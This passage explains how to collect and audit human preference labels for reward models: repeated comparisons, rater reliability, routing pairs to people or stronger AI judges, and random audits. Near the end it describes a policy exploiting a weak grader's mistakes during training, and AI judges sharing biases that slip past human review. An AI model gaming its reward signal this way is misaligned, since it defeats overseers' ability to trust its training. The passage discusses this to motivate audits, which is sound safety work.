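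Real raters are probably somewhere in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time, as they would if they picked the output they really preferred 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two people with identical preferences would then also agree 68% of the time. If different people agree on only 59% of pairs, noise can't explain all of their disagreement, and their real preferences match on about 75% of pairs.

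Repeats can also show how strong a person's preference is, if people answer more consistently when their preferences are stronger, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters preferred A by 2 and 40% preferred B by 4, collecting one answer per person will rank A first no matter how many people answer, even though B has the higher average reward.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many repeats are needed to get the average ranking right when people compare language models on various tasks. It doesn't assume any link between one person's preferences and another's. The answer depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average reward between any two models.

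The obvious method estimates each person's difference in reward separately, limits each estimate to the possible range, and averages the results. The number of repeats it needs grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², so halving the gap Δ requires at least four times as many. When the true difference is at the top of the range, random errors can lower the estimate but can't raise it, and adding more people doesn't correct the resulting bias.

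Aiyer and Shao reduce the bias with a different formula. If A wins W of a person's d comparisons, the estimated difference in Bradley-Terry units is

H_W − H_(d−W)

where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0. The remaining bias shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats grows only as log(1/Δ), and halving the gap adds a roughly constant number. They prove that no method can improve on this rate. The reason is that two populations with opposite average rankings can produce exactly the same pattern of answers when each person answers only a few times.

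A logarithmic number of answers per person can still be a lot of work. In the example with A and B, this formula ranks A above B when each person gives 11 answers, even with unlimited people. B ranks higher only once each person gives 12. Twelve comparisons take one rater 39 minutes, so 100 hours would be enough for about 150 people to judge a single pair.

Their randomised method needs far fewer answers on average. It draws a random number of repeats for each person. Large numbers are rare, so it gives extra weight to the later answers in long runs. In their synthetic tests, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task. A collector could stop even earlier, once a person's answers first differ, because the formula doesn't use any answers after that.

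The tests used synthetic data and simulated people based on votes from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The method assumes that repeated answers are independent, but real people may remember their first answer and repeat it. It also assumes that consistency reflects strength of preference in the same way for everyone, so it will mistake a careful rater's mild preference for a strong one. A collector who only wants to know which output wins more comparisons doesn't need these repeats.

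### Choosing who answers

A collector can choose the rater along with the question. Liu and colleagues describe methods that do this with the reliability model introduced earlier, in which β multiplies the difference in rewards. The Fisher information from one answer about that difference is then

β² × p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that this particular rater picks the first output. For an even pair, a rater with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. When the rewards differ by 2, the less reliable rater provides more, 0.105 compared with 0.071, because the reliable rater's answer is nearly certain beforehand. The most reliable raters are therefore most useful on close pairs.

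A single reliability parameter β per person can be misleading, because someone may judge code well and medical advice badly. Liu and colleagues cite methods that let reliability depend on the type of prompt or the rater's background.

A more serious problem is that these methods usually estimate β from how well a person's answers fit the learned rewards. Suppose most raters prefer accurate answers, a minority prefer short ones, and everyone picks their preferred output 80% of the time. The model learns the majority's preferences first. If the two groups prefer different outputs in half of the pairs, a minority rater will choose the output with the higher learned reward 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of the time. Their estimated β will be about zero, and so will the expected information from their answers. The method will stop selecting them, although they are as careful as everyone else, and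 the reward model will move further towards the majority's preferences.

To avoid this, a collector can measure reliability by how often people give the same answer when asked a question again, which doesn't penalise unusual preferences. Someone who always picks the longer output would also pass that test, so it helps to add a few questions with known answers. Giving every rater a minimum share of randomly chosen questions keeps minority preferences in the data even if the reliability estimates are wrong.

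### Routing hard questions to people

With routing, a cheap AI model labels the pairs on which it is confident, and people or a stronger AI judge label the rest. Suppose the cheap model is confident about 80% of pairs and wrong on 5% of those, but wrong on 40% of the others, for an overall error rate of 12%. If people who are wrong 20% of the time label the uncertain pairs, the error rate falls to 8%. If they label the same number of random pairs instead, it rises to 13.6%, because many of the labels they replace were more reliable than theirs. With this routing, the 1,846 comparisons in the running example would be enough to label about 9,200 pairs.

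Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, claim that routing can match full human labelling with only 6% to 7% of the human answers. Their procedure is:

1. An AI judge, such as GPT-4o, picks a winner in every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these choices and predicts the gap in reward between each winner and loser.
3. If the reward model strongly favours the winner, the choice stands. If it strongly favours the loser, the procedure reverses the choice without asking anyone.
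4. People answer a batch of the remaining questions, starting with those where the reward model leans most towards the loser.
5. A new reward model learns from the human answers, each counted four times, and from the AI judge's choices, without many of the doubtful ones. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat.

On a dataset of conversations, this raised accuracy on new pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Asking people about the same number of random pairs helped much less. Policies trained on the resulting labels also did slightly better than policies trained on all the human labels, according to an AI judge.

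However, the "human" answers in these experiments came from existing datasets. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human choices, then reversed the 25% of conversation choices and 20% of summary choices that didn't match its predictions. They did this to remove mistakes, and policies trained on the revised choices did perform better. But the revised choices contain information from the whole human dataset, including the 93% or 94% of answers that the method supposedly doesn't need. They are probably also easier for a reward model to predict. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works for someone who has collected only 6% of the answers.

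Even 6% of that dataset is about 9,700 comparisons, more than five times what the running example's budget covers. Accuracy also depended on how the method used the human answers. In a test with a weaker AI judge, five rounds of human answers raised accuracy on conversations only from 75.0% to 75.8% when each answer counted once and the doubtful AI choices stayed in the training data. Giving the human answers extra weight and removing the doubtful AI choices brought accuracy to 87.7%.

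### Routing to a stronger AI model

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send the questions a reward model is uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. People supplied the roughly 6,800 comparisons that trained the reward model but answered none of the routed questions. The uncertainty score measures how far a pair is from the reward model's training data, so a pair on which people are known to be evenly split can have low uncertainty. This is sensible because a stronger judge couldn't resolve such a split.

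The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the reward model passed its most uncertain pairs to the judge, and when it passed the same number of pairs chosen at random.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Routing by uncertainty achieved most of the possible gain with less than half of the judge calls. But the judge took 16% to 70% longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, after subtracting the reward model's own running time. If people also take longer on hard questions, counting questions will overstate how much rater time routing saves.

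*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses routing while training a policy. The policy generates 20 outputs for each prompt, and each of 20 small reward models selects the output it scores highest. When their choices are spread across many outputs, AERO gets a comparison from an outside judge. When they mostly agree, AERO takes the pair they are most confident about and uses the average of their predictions to choose the winner. In the experiments, the outside judge was another reward model, so again no people were involved.

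Over three training runs of a small Llama model, AERO used 81,800 outside answers, 57% fewer than the 192,000 that ordinary online training used. It needed about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67, mostly because it generated ten times as many outputs. Each run therefore used 36,700 fewer answers and about 31 more GPU-hours. At 195 seconds per answer, people would have needed about 2,000 hours to give those 36,700 answers, so the extra computing would be well worth paying for.

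The trained model did at least as well on most measures as one trained the ordinary way, though a larger model showed no clear difference on one benchmark. Choosing which prompts to send out also mattered, since the policy did worse at every budget Singhal and colleagues compared when they sent the same share at random.

AERO sets its own disagreement threshold in each batch, and this may request more outside answers than necessary. In a single run that sent only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement to the outside judge, training used 10,400 outside answers, and the resulting policy beat the original model 66% of the time. With AERO's own threshold, training used about 27,000 outside answers, and the policy won 64% to 65% of the time. The judge that supplied the training answers also decided the winners, so the result needs to be confirmed with an independent judge.

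### Auditing the easy answers

The main objection to routing is that nobody checks confident mistakes. If an AI judge favors an assertive tone and a reward model learns this preference from it, the two will agree, and a person will never see the pairs they get wrong. In the example above, routing reduced the error rate from 12% to 8%, but half the remaining errors were in answers that the cheap model was confident about. RLTHF also puts confident AI choices back into the training data, so a shared mistake can persist through every round.

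AERO's results show this problem. Singhal and colleagues had the outside judge check 6,381 pairs that the small reward models had labelled themselves. The judge agreed with only 76.4% of the labels, even though AERO had classed these pairs as safe. The mistakes affected only the policy, because AERO trains its reward models solely on outside answers.

A collector can look for such mistakes by having people judge a random sample of the pairs that the AI model answered. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of them and the auditors are always right. A sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

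1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456 comparisons

In the running example, the smaller audit would take about three hours and the larger one nearly 25.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they are right 80% of the time, they will disagree with the model on 20% of pairs when it is never wrong and on 23% when it is wrong on 5%. Estimating the model's error rate to within two percentage points would then take about 4,700 comparisons, or 256 hours. Precise audits are therefore realistic only for questions that a careful person can settle, such as whether a claim is true. A smaller audit can still find large problems. If the model is wrong on 24% of pairs, the same auditors will disagree with it on 34%, and 200 comparisons are enough to tell 34% from 20%. Making this comparison requires an estimate of the auditors' own error rate, which can come from repeated questions and questions with known answers.

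In RLTHF's audit, people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, all from the confident group. That is at most 161 pairs in the conversation dataset. The audit can reveal that the AI judge has badly misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a mistake that affects only one topic. Sampling each important topic separately and weighting the results by topic size would help.

Audits need repeating during training, because a policy can learn to exploit the cheap model's mistakes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small language model to write stories, with rewards from a weak AI grader. After every 50 training steps, Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model standing in for a human expert, graded 100 randomly chosen stories, and training paused if the expert's scores had clearly fallen. When the same kind of model trained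 on the weak grader's scores without corrections, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps.

Ye and Benton also used the expert's written feedback to improve the weak grader's instructions. Choosing stories at random worked at least as well as choosing those on which the grader's scores varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. A collector can therefore use a random audit both to catch mistakes and to correct the grader. In the running example, scoring 100 outputs on one dimension takes just under three hours, so even ten such audits would use 29 of the 100 hours.
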